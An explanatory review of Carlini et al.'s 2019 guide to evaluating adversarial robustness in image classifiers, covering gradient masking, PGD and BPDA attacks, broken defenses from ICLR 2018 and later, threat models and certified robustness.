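# Carlini et al.'s "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" and the norms for credible robustness claims

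## Why early claims of robustness failed, 2013 to 2018

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, is a guide to testing whether a machine learning model withstands deliberate attack. In the five years or so before it appeared, researchers published many defenses for image classifiers, which are changes to a model or system meant to make it withstand attack. Other researchers quickly broke most of these defenses. The original testing was usually at fault, because people tried a few existing attacks on their own defense and, when those failed, reported that the model was robust.

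### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture based on its pixel values. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017), on the research blog cleverhans, recounts the standard example, in which a small, carefully computed pattern of changes to a photograph of a panda makes the classifier label it a gibbon with high confidence, although a person still sees a panda.

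Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to each that would produce a label of their choosing. The altered copies looked the same as the originals, but AlexNet labelled all those shown in the paper "ostrich". Random changes do far less harm. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time under random noise that made the digits hard to read, while chosen changes about a sixteenth as large made it wrong every time. Testers therefore have to search for harmful changes, because random sampling will mostly miss them. Szegedy and colleagues also found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled another, even one trained on different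 data. Researchers call this transfer, and they later used it to expose several bad defenses.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) produced the panda picture and offered an explanation. Much of what a neural network does is add up weighted inputs. If an image has n values and the weights have average size m, shifting every value by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the sum by ε × m × n. The total therefore grows with the size of the image, even though the shift in each pixel stays tiny. With 100,000 values and the paper's ε of 0.007, which matched the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, the sum moves by 700 times m.

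That ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities under which a defense is supposed to hold. Most work of this period measured the change from an image x to its altered copy x′ with the ℓ∞ norm, which is simply the largest change to any single value:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = max( |x′₁ − x₁|, …, |x′ₙ − xₙ| )

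An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows every pixel to change by up to ε. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, a common budget is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 of 256 brightness levels. Some papers use the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016) conceded in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm exactly matches what people notice. But a fixed budget gives "slightly altered" a definition that anyone can check.

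### Projected gradient descent

An attacker searches inside the budget using gradients, which are also used to train the network. The loss measures how wrong the model's output is, and its gradient with respect to the image gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size ε in that direction and called this the fast gradient sign method. It takes little computation, and it relies on the loss rising in a straight line all the way to the edge of the budget.

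Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for many small steps. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit.
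5. Repeat from step 2, and perhaps run the whole search again from other starting points.

In symbols, with y the correct label and Π the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

If a pixel has an original value of 100 and the budget is 8, projected gradient descent (PGD) must keep it between 92 and 108. If the search starts the pixel at 103 and raises it in steps of 2, it reaches 109 on the third step, and the projection returns it to 108. The method is called "descent" even though the attack climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for defenses.

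Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model whose measured robustness varied with the choice of attack. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Under the same perturbation budget, its robust accuracy, the share it still classified correctly under attack, was 56.1% against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Any reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) makes the equivalent point that any attack gives a valid lower bound on the true risk. How close that bound is to the true risk depends on how good the attack is.

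### Gradient masking

An attack that follows gradients can also fail because the gradients are useless, even though the adversarial inputs still exist. This is called gradient masking. The first prominent defense to fail for this reason was defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then fooled the defended networks on 100% of images, with changes hardly larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

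Carlini and Wagner also worked out why older attacks had failed against defensive distillation. A classifier ends with a function called softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities. Defensive distillation divides the scores by a constant, typically 100, during training but not when the network is in use. The network therefore learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. Without the division, these scores push the probabilities so close to 1 and 0 that the gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The older attacks relied on this gradient, so they stopped making progress. Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by computing their gradients from the raw scores.

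*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named gradient masking and demonstrated a way around it that doesn't need the defended model's gradients. The attacker queries the model, trains a substitute on its outputs, and creates adversarial examples using the substitute. Direct attacks fooled one digit classifier trained on slightly altered images 10.12% of the time, while examples made on the substitute fooled it 38.54% of the time. Training with larger alterations reduced both rates to around 1%, so the gap came from training against changes that were too small.

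Training on altered images can produce masking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied networks trained on examples from one-step attacks. A network can achieve a low loss in such training either by resisting small changes or by having a loss surface so sharply curved around each image that a single gradient step produces only a weak attack. Large networks tended to develop the curved surface. One such classifier for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, mislabelled 26.6% of the examples that a one-step attack computed on the classifier itself, and 36.3% of those computed on an unrelated, undefended network.

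Attempts to detect adversarial examples also failed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detectors they examined, using attacks built for each.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

By 2018, specialists knew about gradient masking and routinely tested defenses with iterative attacks such as PGD, but some new defenses seemed to withstand even these attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) traced most of this apparent robustness to defenses whose design inevitably made gradients less useful to attacks. They identified three types of obfuscated gradients and gave an attack technique for overcoming each.

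Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense contains an operation with no usable derivative or its arithmetic is unstable. Stochastic gradients come from defenses that randomize the network or its input, so a gradient computed for one random draw is unreliable for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a network or an optimization loop many times before classifying. The repeated steps act as an extremely deep network, and the gradient shrinks to almost zero or grows extremely large during backpropagation.

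Shattering can happen when a defense puts a denoising step g before an ordinary classifier f, so that the defended model computes f(g(x)). Suppose g rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. Most small changes to a pixel don't change its rounded value, so the derivative of g is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to move in.

But g has to leave ordinary pictures nearly unchanged, or the classifier would stop working on them. So g(x) ≈ x, and the slope of g is, on average, roughly 1. The attacker runs the image forward through the real g and f to get the true loss. On the way back, the attacker computes the gradient of f at g(x) and applies it directly to x, as though g were the identity function. Each step is slightly off, but the errors matter little over many steps. Athalye and colleagues named the general technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It allows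 any smooth stand-in for the awkward operation, as long as the stand-in is used only on the backward pass. When they used the approximation in both directions, the attack became many times weaker against one defense and useless against another.

When a defense is randomized, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Ten draws per step were enough to defeat a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network. When a defense runs a long loop of computation, the attacker can sometimes avoid sending the gradient back through the loop by searching over a different variable, such as the input to an image generator.

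### The nine defenses of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined the defense papers accepted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, to see how common the problem was. They excluded two papers with mathematical proofs and one that argued only black-box security, meaning robustness against attackers who can only query the model or have incomplete knowledge of it. The remaining nine papers all argued robustness against white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Athalye and colleagues stayed within each paper's threat model, so a successful attack contradicted the paper's own claim.

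Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

| Defense | Data | What spoils the gradient | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattering | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattering | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattering | ℓ2, 0.005 | 0% |
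| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Randomness | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | ℓ2, 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | Nothing | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Nothing | ℓ∞, 0.015 | 15% |

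All nine papers were peer-reviewed and argued that their defenses withstood attacks adapted to them, but the attacks they tried were weak. The paper on thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, even introduced an attack designed for these discrete inputs. That attack left the model with 50% accuracy, while the one by Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0%. The paper on stochastic activation pruning tested only an attack that took a single gradient step. The paper on random resizing dismissed an attack over many random draws as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues ran one and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

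Nine papers from one conference are a small sample, and Ma et al. had explicitly offered local intrinsic dimensionality as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. Defense-GAN, which was only partially broken, replaces each image with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye et al. found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, so a perfect version of the defense would have had 0% accuracy. The defense partly held up only because its actual search for the nearest image was imprecise and often altered those examples enough that they no longer worked. A second attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

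### Why adversarial training survived

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples, with their correct labels, until it classifies them correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem in two layers:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the most damaging change δ within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the damage. PGD repeats the inner search at every training step. Tramèr and colleagues had found that a network trained on one-step examples can reach a low training loss by curving its loss surface. This is much harder when the search takes several steps from a random start, and the remaining way to lower the loss is to classify the altered images correctly.

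Athalye and colleagues concluded that this defense does not obscure its gradients. Gradient-based attacks worked normally on it, and the robust accuracy they measured, 47%, was close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published for their own model. The original evaluation had also passed every check for masking on the list below. Thermometer encoding's inventors had combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy, but the combination kept only 30% under the new attack. This was less than adversarial training kept alone, because the combined model had trained against the weaker special attack.

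Adversarial training, the defense that survived, was only partly effective. On CIFAR-10, the trained network still misclassified more than half the test images after changes that people barely see, and its accuracy on unaltered images dropped from 95.2% to 87.3%. Small networks could not learn under the procedure, and training within an ℓ∞ budget gave only limited protection against changes measured in other ways. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory".

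### Five signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a tester suspect that the attack is faulty before crediting the defense. A working attack could not produce any of them, but gradient masking may occur even when none of them appears.

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can do everything a single step can and then continue, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
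- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. Extra knowledge cannot hurt an attacker. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 80% against its inventors' white-box attack and 67% against examples transferred from another model, a warning already present in their own results.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget do not reach 100% success. An attacker who may change anything can replace the picture altogether. Mądry and colleagues pointed to an earlier defense with a reported accuracy of 70% at a budget of 0.7, although a budget above 0.5 already lets an attacker turn every image uniformly grey.
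- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradients find none. Blind sampling, even of 100,000 points, should not beat a directed search, so the gradients must be pointing the wrong way.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change that a small budget allows is also available under a larger one, and a significantly larger budget should let in many more.

### Carlini's advice page

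The study won a best paper award at another large conference, ICML 2018. The award came with a second talk, which Nicholas Carlini used to give advice on testing. He published the advice on his website as *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018). The page is the direct predecessor of the 2019 paper, and a notice at the top now directs readers to that paper. Much of the advice is practical. For instance, it recommends running attacks for at least 1,000 iterations, because no sensible threat model allows an attacker to compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

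The first requirement of a robustness evaluation is to attack the specific defense, which Carlini explains with a cipher. Suppose someone encrypts messages by shifting every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and an attacker decrypts them by shifting back 13. The designer responds by shifting 14 places instead. Anyone who knows about the change can shift back 14, but the new cipher is secure by the standard of many defense papers because the old attack now produces gibberish. The designer could go through all 26 shifts, and then other rearrangements of the alphabet, stopping the previous attack each time without making the messages any safer.

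For readers unpersuaded by the cipher, Carlini argued that another defense that worked against attacks fixed in advance would add nothing to the state of the art, because well over half of the more than 200 existing defense papers already described one. He also objected to what he called the most common comparison in the literature, which sets side by side scores measured against different attacks. If defense A scores 90% against a fixed set of attacks and defense B scores 10% against attacks designed to break it, nobody can conclude that A is 80 points better.

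## What the 2019 paper asks of a robustness claim

Carlini's advice page grew into a paper of about twenty pages, which he and eight colleagues released on 18 February 2019. Four of the nine worked at Google Brain (Nicholas Carlini, Nicolas Papernot, Ian Goodfellow and Alexey Kurakin), three at MIT (Anish Athalye, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Mądry) and two at the University of Tübingen (Wieland Brendel and Jonas Rauber). Some of them had worked on two earlier defenses. Papernot had helped to invent defensive distillation, Goodfellow had helped to invent thermometer encoding, and Carlini had helped to break both.

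Carlini et al. called the paper a living document. They put its source text in a public repository, invited corrections, and said the author list might change, with names ordered by contribution to the text. After the first release, they revised the repository's version, adding a passage on attackers' computing power and more advice on restarting attacks from several random points, and correcting a formula. The change log doesn't show when they made these revisions, because its only two entries are for the first release and for a note on author order two days later. The repository still lists the original nine contributors.

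### Why test at all

Carlini and colleagues gave three reasons for testing robustness. The obvious one is security, because somebody may profit from getting a malicious program past a virus scanner or an advertisement past an ad blocker.

Testing with an attacker also helps when nobody is attacking, because random trials rarely reveal rare failures. Suppose a system fails once in a billion times. The chance that a million random trials will expose the fault is

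1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.0009995

or just under 0.1%. The tester would almost certainly see the same clean record as for a system that never fails. If a capable attacker searches for a failure on purpose and can't find one, that is much better evidence that bad luck won't produce one either.

The remaining reason is scientific. Some classifiers match or beat people on ordinary pictures, yet small changes to those pictures can push their accuracy below random guessing. Carlini and colleagues took this as a sign that the models classify images in a fundamentally different way from people, so they treated robustness as a separate measure of progress.

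The reason for a test affects its design. A spam filter whose attackers can't access the model needs a different evaluation from a car's vision system whose worst-case performance matters.

### Threat models and falsifiable claims

Whatever their reason, the people proposing a defense have to state a threat model, and it has three parts.

- **Goals.** The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). A virus scanner's makers may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.
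- **Capabilities.** An attacker with no limits could corrupt the network's weights or replace the picture. Most defenses therefore assume that the altered input x′ stays within some distance ε of the original. The right distance depends on the task. For malware, size may not matter at all, provided the altered program still does its damage.
- **Knowledge.** The attack may be white-box or black-box, perhaps with a limit on the number of queries.

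Carlini and colleagues argued that without a threat model, a robustness claim is either trivial or impossible to refute. Suppose researchers claim only that their classifier is "robust". A critic can refute this by painting over the picture. If the researchers can rule that out as something they never meant to stop, they can dismiss any other successful attack in the same way. If they instead claim 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knows the whole system and changes no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels, anyone who gets the accuracy down to 30% within those limits disproves the claim.

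### Two measures of robustness

With a threat model in place, robustness becomes a quantity with a definition. Carlini and colleagues gave two common ones. Write f for the model, L for the loss, y for the correct label and D for the chosen measure of distance. The first measure is the expected worst-case loss within the budget:

average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) < ε of L(f(x′), y) ]

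This is the quantity that adversarial training tries to minimise: the damage from the worst allowed change, averaged over all images. The other measure has no fixed budget:

average over (x, y) of [ min over x′ in A(x, y) of D(x, x′) ]

Here A(x, y) is the set of inputs that count as a success for the attacker, such as all those the model mislabels. The metric averages the size of the smallest change to each image that causes an error. If the smallest successful changes to three images are 2, 6 and 13 brightness levels, the mean is 7. An attacker limited to changes of at most 8 levels fools the model on two of the three.

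These two measures are harder to estimate than ordinary accuracy, which testers can easily estimate from a few hundred random samples. Each measure requires the best possible attack on every image, and finding it usually takes too much computation. Testers therefore use the best attack they have, and a weak one makes the defense look better on either measure.

Both definitions depend on whether a harmful input exists, regardless of how long it takes to find. In the revised text, Carlini and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that slowing an attacker from one second to ten typically achieves nothing. They would have welcomed a proof that every attack needs a prohibitive amount of work, such as 2³⁰ (about a billion) gradient computations, but they knew of no defense with such a proof.

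### What a defender may keep secret

The paper follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883 that designers should assume the attacker knows how the system works. A cipher's users keep the key secret, but they don't rely on hiding the method.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to have a secret, such as a key, if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. The defense may also use fresh random numbers for every input if the attacker knows their distribution. A single random vector that the defender adds to every output is a poor secret, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output they expected from the one they received.

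The paper covers only white-box evaluation, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. A model that withstands such an attacker will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

Critics also have to test a defense against the specific claim made for it. If a defense is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack has to stay within that bound to count as a break. An attack that makes small ℓ∞ changes but exceeds the ℓ2 bound doesn't contradict the claim, though it may still show that the defense has little practical use, and Carlini and colleagues considered such work worth publishing.

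### The case for adaptive attacks

Robustness is what security researchers call a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no attack works. Nobody can try every attack, so the evidence for a defense is that people tried hard to break it and failed, and that evidence is only as strong as their attempts.

The inventors of a defense are badly placed to try to break it, because they are inclined to believe in it. They have spent a long time trying to make it work, and the standard attacks have just failed against it. Carlini and colleagues asked them to act as attackers at this point and do everything they can to prove themselves wrong.

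Carlini had already used his cipher example to argue that testing a defense against existing attacks isn't enough. Designers tuned those attacks against earlier defenses, and the attacks may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as gradient masking. The new defense's inventors have to ask why it might hinder an existing attack, then adapt the attack or design another. Carlini and colleagues considered tests without such adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

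"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" also rejected the "zero-knowledge" threat model, in which the attacker doesn't know that a defense exists. Carlini and Wagner had used it in 2017, but only to show that some detectors failed even against an attacker this weak. The 2019 paper expressed regret that this hadn't been made clear, and asked researchers to stop citing the 2017 work in support of the threat model.

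### When a failed attack counts as evidence

An attack may fail because the defense is good or because the attacker made a mistake. Much of the paper's practical advice is about telling these apart.

A common mistake is to stop the attack too early. The tester should plot the attack's success rate against the number of steps, check that the curve has flattened, then double the number of steps to see whether the result changes. For ℓ∞ changes of 8 brightness levels, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally settle within 100 to 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, and one white-box case took a million steps. The revised paper also recommends plotting the loss, since it may still be rising after the success rate seems to have levelled off, and doubling the number of random starting points, for example from 10 to 20.

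Testers can also check an attack by removing parts of the defense. Designers often add components that have nothing to do with security, perhaps to repair a side effect of the defense. If a tester removes the protective parts, leaves the others in place and still can't fool the model, the remaining parts are probably interfering with the attack. If a defense relies on randomness, the tester can fix the random choice, and if the attack still fails, it is probably faulty.

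Researchers who design a new attack need to test it, because it is easy to invent an attack that would never work on any model. Carlini and colleagues suggested trying the attack on defenses that others have already broken, or on a model built to be weak.

The paper also calls for varied attacks, since running PGD alongside a near-copy of it adds little. Testing only with the attack used in training is dangerous, as one-step adversarial training had shown. The paper recommends at least one attack that doesn't use gradients and one that uses only the model's final label. The label-only attack is slow, but a defense has fewer ways to obstruct it by accident.

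Other requirements help readers judge the result. Researchers should report clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered inputs, because a defense that ruins it may be useless where attacks are rare. If the defense can refuse to classify suspicious inputs, they should show how many ordinary inputs it refuses at different settings. When they compare their defense with an older one whose accuracy fell from 99% to 80% under a later attack, they have to use the 80% figure.

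Researchers who claim a defense is robust should also release their code and the exact trained model they tested, since even careful evaluations can contain subtle errors. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied the ICLR 2018 defenses, they spent five times longer rebuilding them than testing them.

### Counting image by image

Testers who run several attacks can combine the results in two ways, and Carlini and colleagues insisted on the stricter one. Suppose there are ten images, and attack A fools the model on images 1 to 5 and attack B on images 4 to 8. In the table, 1 means the model still answers correctly and 0 means the attack fooled it.

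| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Attack B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Worse of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

Each attack alone suggests a robust accuracy of 50%. But an attacker can use whichever one works on the image at hand, and then only images 9 and 10 survive. If f(a(x)) is the entry for attack a on image x, the correct figure is

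mean over x of [ min over a of f(a(x)) ] = 20%

and the misleading one is

min over a of [ mean over x of f(a(x)) ] = 50%

The first release misprinted the second formula, which was corrected in the repository. Carlini and colleagues noted that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined result. Counting by image still helps with the common case where one defense looks better against attack X and another against attack Y. Readers can tell from the combined figures which is stronger, as long as both defenses have the same threat model.

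### A checklist with a warning

The paper gathers this advice into a checklist with separate groups for severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases. A severe flaw, such as having no threat model or no adaptive attack, can invalidate the whole claim. The first item in the severe-flaws group is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly.

Carlini and colleagues called the checklist items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could meet all of them, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest defenses known at the time, did not. They included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in several past evaluations, so the list can't account for new mistakes that inventors will make with new kinds of defense. They expected the common mistakes to change. They also wanted outsiders to keep re-testing defenses even if every inventor followed the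 advice, and counted only one re-evaluation paper for every ten that proposed a defense.

*On Adaptive Attacks* (2020) supports the warning. It breaks another set of defenses, finds that no single strategy would have worked on all of them, and concludes that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". A reviewer can easily see whether researchers have run each test on the list, but judging whether they thought hard about their own defense takes much more work.

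### Are small changes the right threat?

Most of the defenses at issue assumed small changes to the input, measured in an ℓp norm such as ℓ∞ or ℓ2. Seven months before the paper appeared, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that such work mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security problem.

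They looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only with an unnoticeable change, and found no compelling example. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the video as visibly as they like, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers design their images from scratch, so they don't need to stay close to an original. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The ℓp norms are also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it is a large change in any of these norms.

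Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple comparison, the "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and hopes that the model will get an ordinary image wrong. Many defenses make this attack more likely to succeed. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 model on unaltered images, so the attack would succeed against it more than twice as often as it would without that training.

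They also tested the corresponding MNIST defense, which nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ budget. When they changed only the background of each picture, leaving the digit readable, accuracy fell to 0%. Random lines drawn across the image typically caused an error within about six tries. The defense never claimed to resist such changes, so this was not a break by the 2019 paper's rules, but it does show how little the original claim covered.

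Goodfellow co-wrote both papers and recorded some disagreement in the first. He thought research on small changes could be useful basic science with later benefits for security. He also thought how much accuracy is worth giving up for robustness depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison, a defended model beat an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

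Carlini and colleagues accepted much of the criticism and called the small-change threat model "highly limited". They replied that resisting small changes doesn't prove a model safe against realistic attackers, but failing to resist them almost certainly means it is unsafe. An attacker who can change a picture in any way can also make a small change. This argument is convincing when the attacker controls the exact pixel values, but less so when the attacker is painting on a road sign. It justifies rejecting a defense that small changes defeat, but gives no reason to expect that a defense that withstands them will protect a real product. The checklist partly allows for this by requiring that a defense with a security purpose model a realistic attacker and that its inventors justify any ℓp limit.

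Whether progress on small changes carries over to other errors is an empirical question. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought it seemed not to. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) then offered evidence that adversarial examples and mistakes on randomly noisy images come from the same underlying weakness, so work on one should help with the other. This gives research on small changes more practical relevance than the earlier critique allowed.

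The LessWrong post *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* separates these two purposes, and one commenter observed that many papers on unnoticeable changes don't explain which one they serve. Researchers have largely kept the small-change model while admitting its limits. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still defines attacks by an ℓp budget and treats white-box attacks as the focus of rigorous testing. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) calls the model "a natural starting point", but objects that it applies one limit to every image and every direction of change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the model as a threat model and "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

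### Proofs and their limits

Where a mathematical proof was available, Carlini and colleagues preferred it to all of these tests. Attacks give only an upper bound on robustness, while a proof gives a lower bound. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) likewise argues that proofs offer a way out of the "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and defenders.

In 2019 the available methods for proving robustness mostly needed networks designed for them, and the guarantees were small. The best defenses without proofs often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude greater. Checking an arbitrary network, even one of modest size, often took too much computation. Computation time is still a problem. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), the most thorough standard method certified 86% of test images on a network with a single hidden layer, but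 took about five and a half hours per image. The fastest method to match that result took 45 minutes. A much faster one took about 20 seconds but certified 52%.

A proof also usually covers only particular images. It can show that no change smaller than ε will fool the model on a thousand test pictures, but not that the same holds for the next picture a user submits. Carlini and colleagues regarded this as the main difference from proofs in cryptography. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect more security than certification provides.

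Finally, the guarantee holds only "if the proof is correct", and the software that produces the proof may have bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable weaknesses in an existing certifier, two from programming errors and one from rounding in computer arithmetic. Someone who chose a model's initial weights could use one of the programming errors to make the certifier approve images on which the model was not robust. They could then publish the model online, and anyone who checked it with that certifier would believe the false claim.

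## Image classifiers after the paper, 2019 to 2026

Researchers adopted adaptive attacks quickly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported that close to none of the defenses were tested with them in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. They took the first two figures from earlier re-evaluations by Carlini, Wagner and Athalye, so those shares seem to describe the papers in those studies, not the whole field. They partly credited recent guidelines for the change. Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, three of the paper's four authors, had helped write the 2019 guide, so they were partly judging their own work.

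Outsiders had a similar impression. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) says researchers were quickly adopting the convention. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the high bar with greatly reducing the number of low-quality defenses that get attention.

### Thirteen more defenses

Defenses still failed even as testing improved. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences and reduced the accuracy of each well below what its developers had claimed. Almost all the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Researchers behind twelve of the thirteen defenses replied and confirmed the new results.

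Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate distinct ideas, and if two looked likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. Because the sample wasn't random, breaking all thirteen doesn't show that every defense of the period would have failed. The team reported every defense they initially selected, so they didn't leave out any that survived.

Some of the attacks succeeded only partially. One defense uses a separate adversarially trained detector for each class. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand attack, but they cut its robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another.

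In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues called the problem with defense evaluations "methodological rather than technical" because they needed no new techniques to break the defenses they studied. Athalye and colleagues had to invent some of their attacks in 2018, but by 2020 the necessary tools were all in the literature. Researchers proposing defenses were using those tools badly. Many took an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense and ran it unchanged on their own defense.

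Other evaluations gave the attack the wrong goal. In the second version of the detector defense, the model chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score, and the inventors' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. The attack could raise these to 9 and 7, which would count as progress toward its goal, but the model would still choose the correct class. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, raising its score relative to the highest score among the other classes.

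### k-Winners-Take-All

One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to mask its gradients. At each layer, the network keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and the outputs are 5.00, 3.00, 2.99 and 1.00, the next layer receives 5.00, 3.00, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture lowers the second output to 2.98, the next layer instead receives 5.00, 0, 2.99 and 0.

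These switches make the loss jump repeatedly as the image changes, with very short, roughly level stretches between jumps. Tramèr and colleagues saw such jumps when they changed the image by no more than 0.1%. The gradient describes only the level stretch around the current image, so it gives PGD no information about the jumps.

The inventors, Xiao and colleagues, had run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and hadn't repeated them. For a black-box test, they used adversarial examples made on an independently trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest such attack. But two networks with the same design can differ a lot internally if they start from different weights, and adversarial examples then transfer poorly between them. Xiao and colleagues ran no attack that queried the defended model for its scores or labels, and they didn't plot accuracy against the size of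 the change to the image, a plot that can reveal gradient masking.

Running PGD for 400 steps didn't solve the problem, since it seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Tramèr and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over the area around the image. At each step, they drew 10,000 random changes δ, typically about as large as the budget of 8 brightness levels, and used each one with its opposite, which made 20,000 in all. They then moved the image according to

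g(x) ∝ sum over δ of [ ∇ₓL(f(x + δ), y) + ∇ₓL(f(x − δ), y) ]

Each of these gradients is mostly noise, but summing them cancels much of the noise and leaves the general direction in which the loss rises. A hundred steps take two million gradient computations per image, which is a lot, but far fewer than the billion or so that Carlini and colleagues gave as an example of a prohibitive number.

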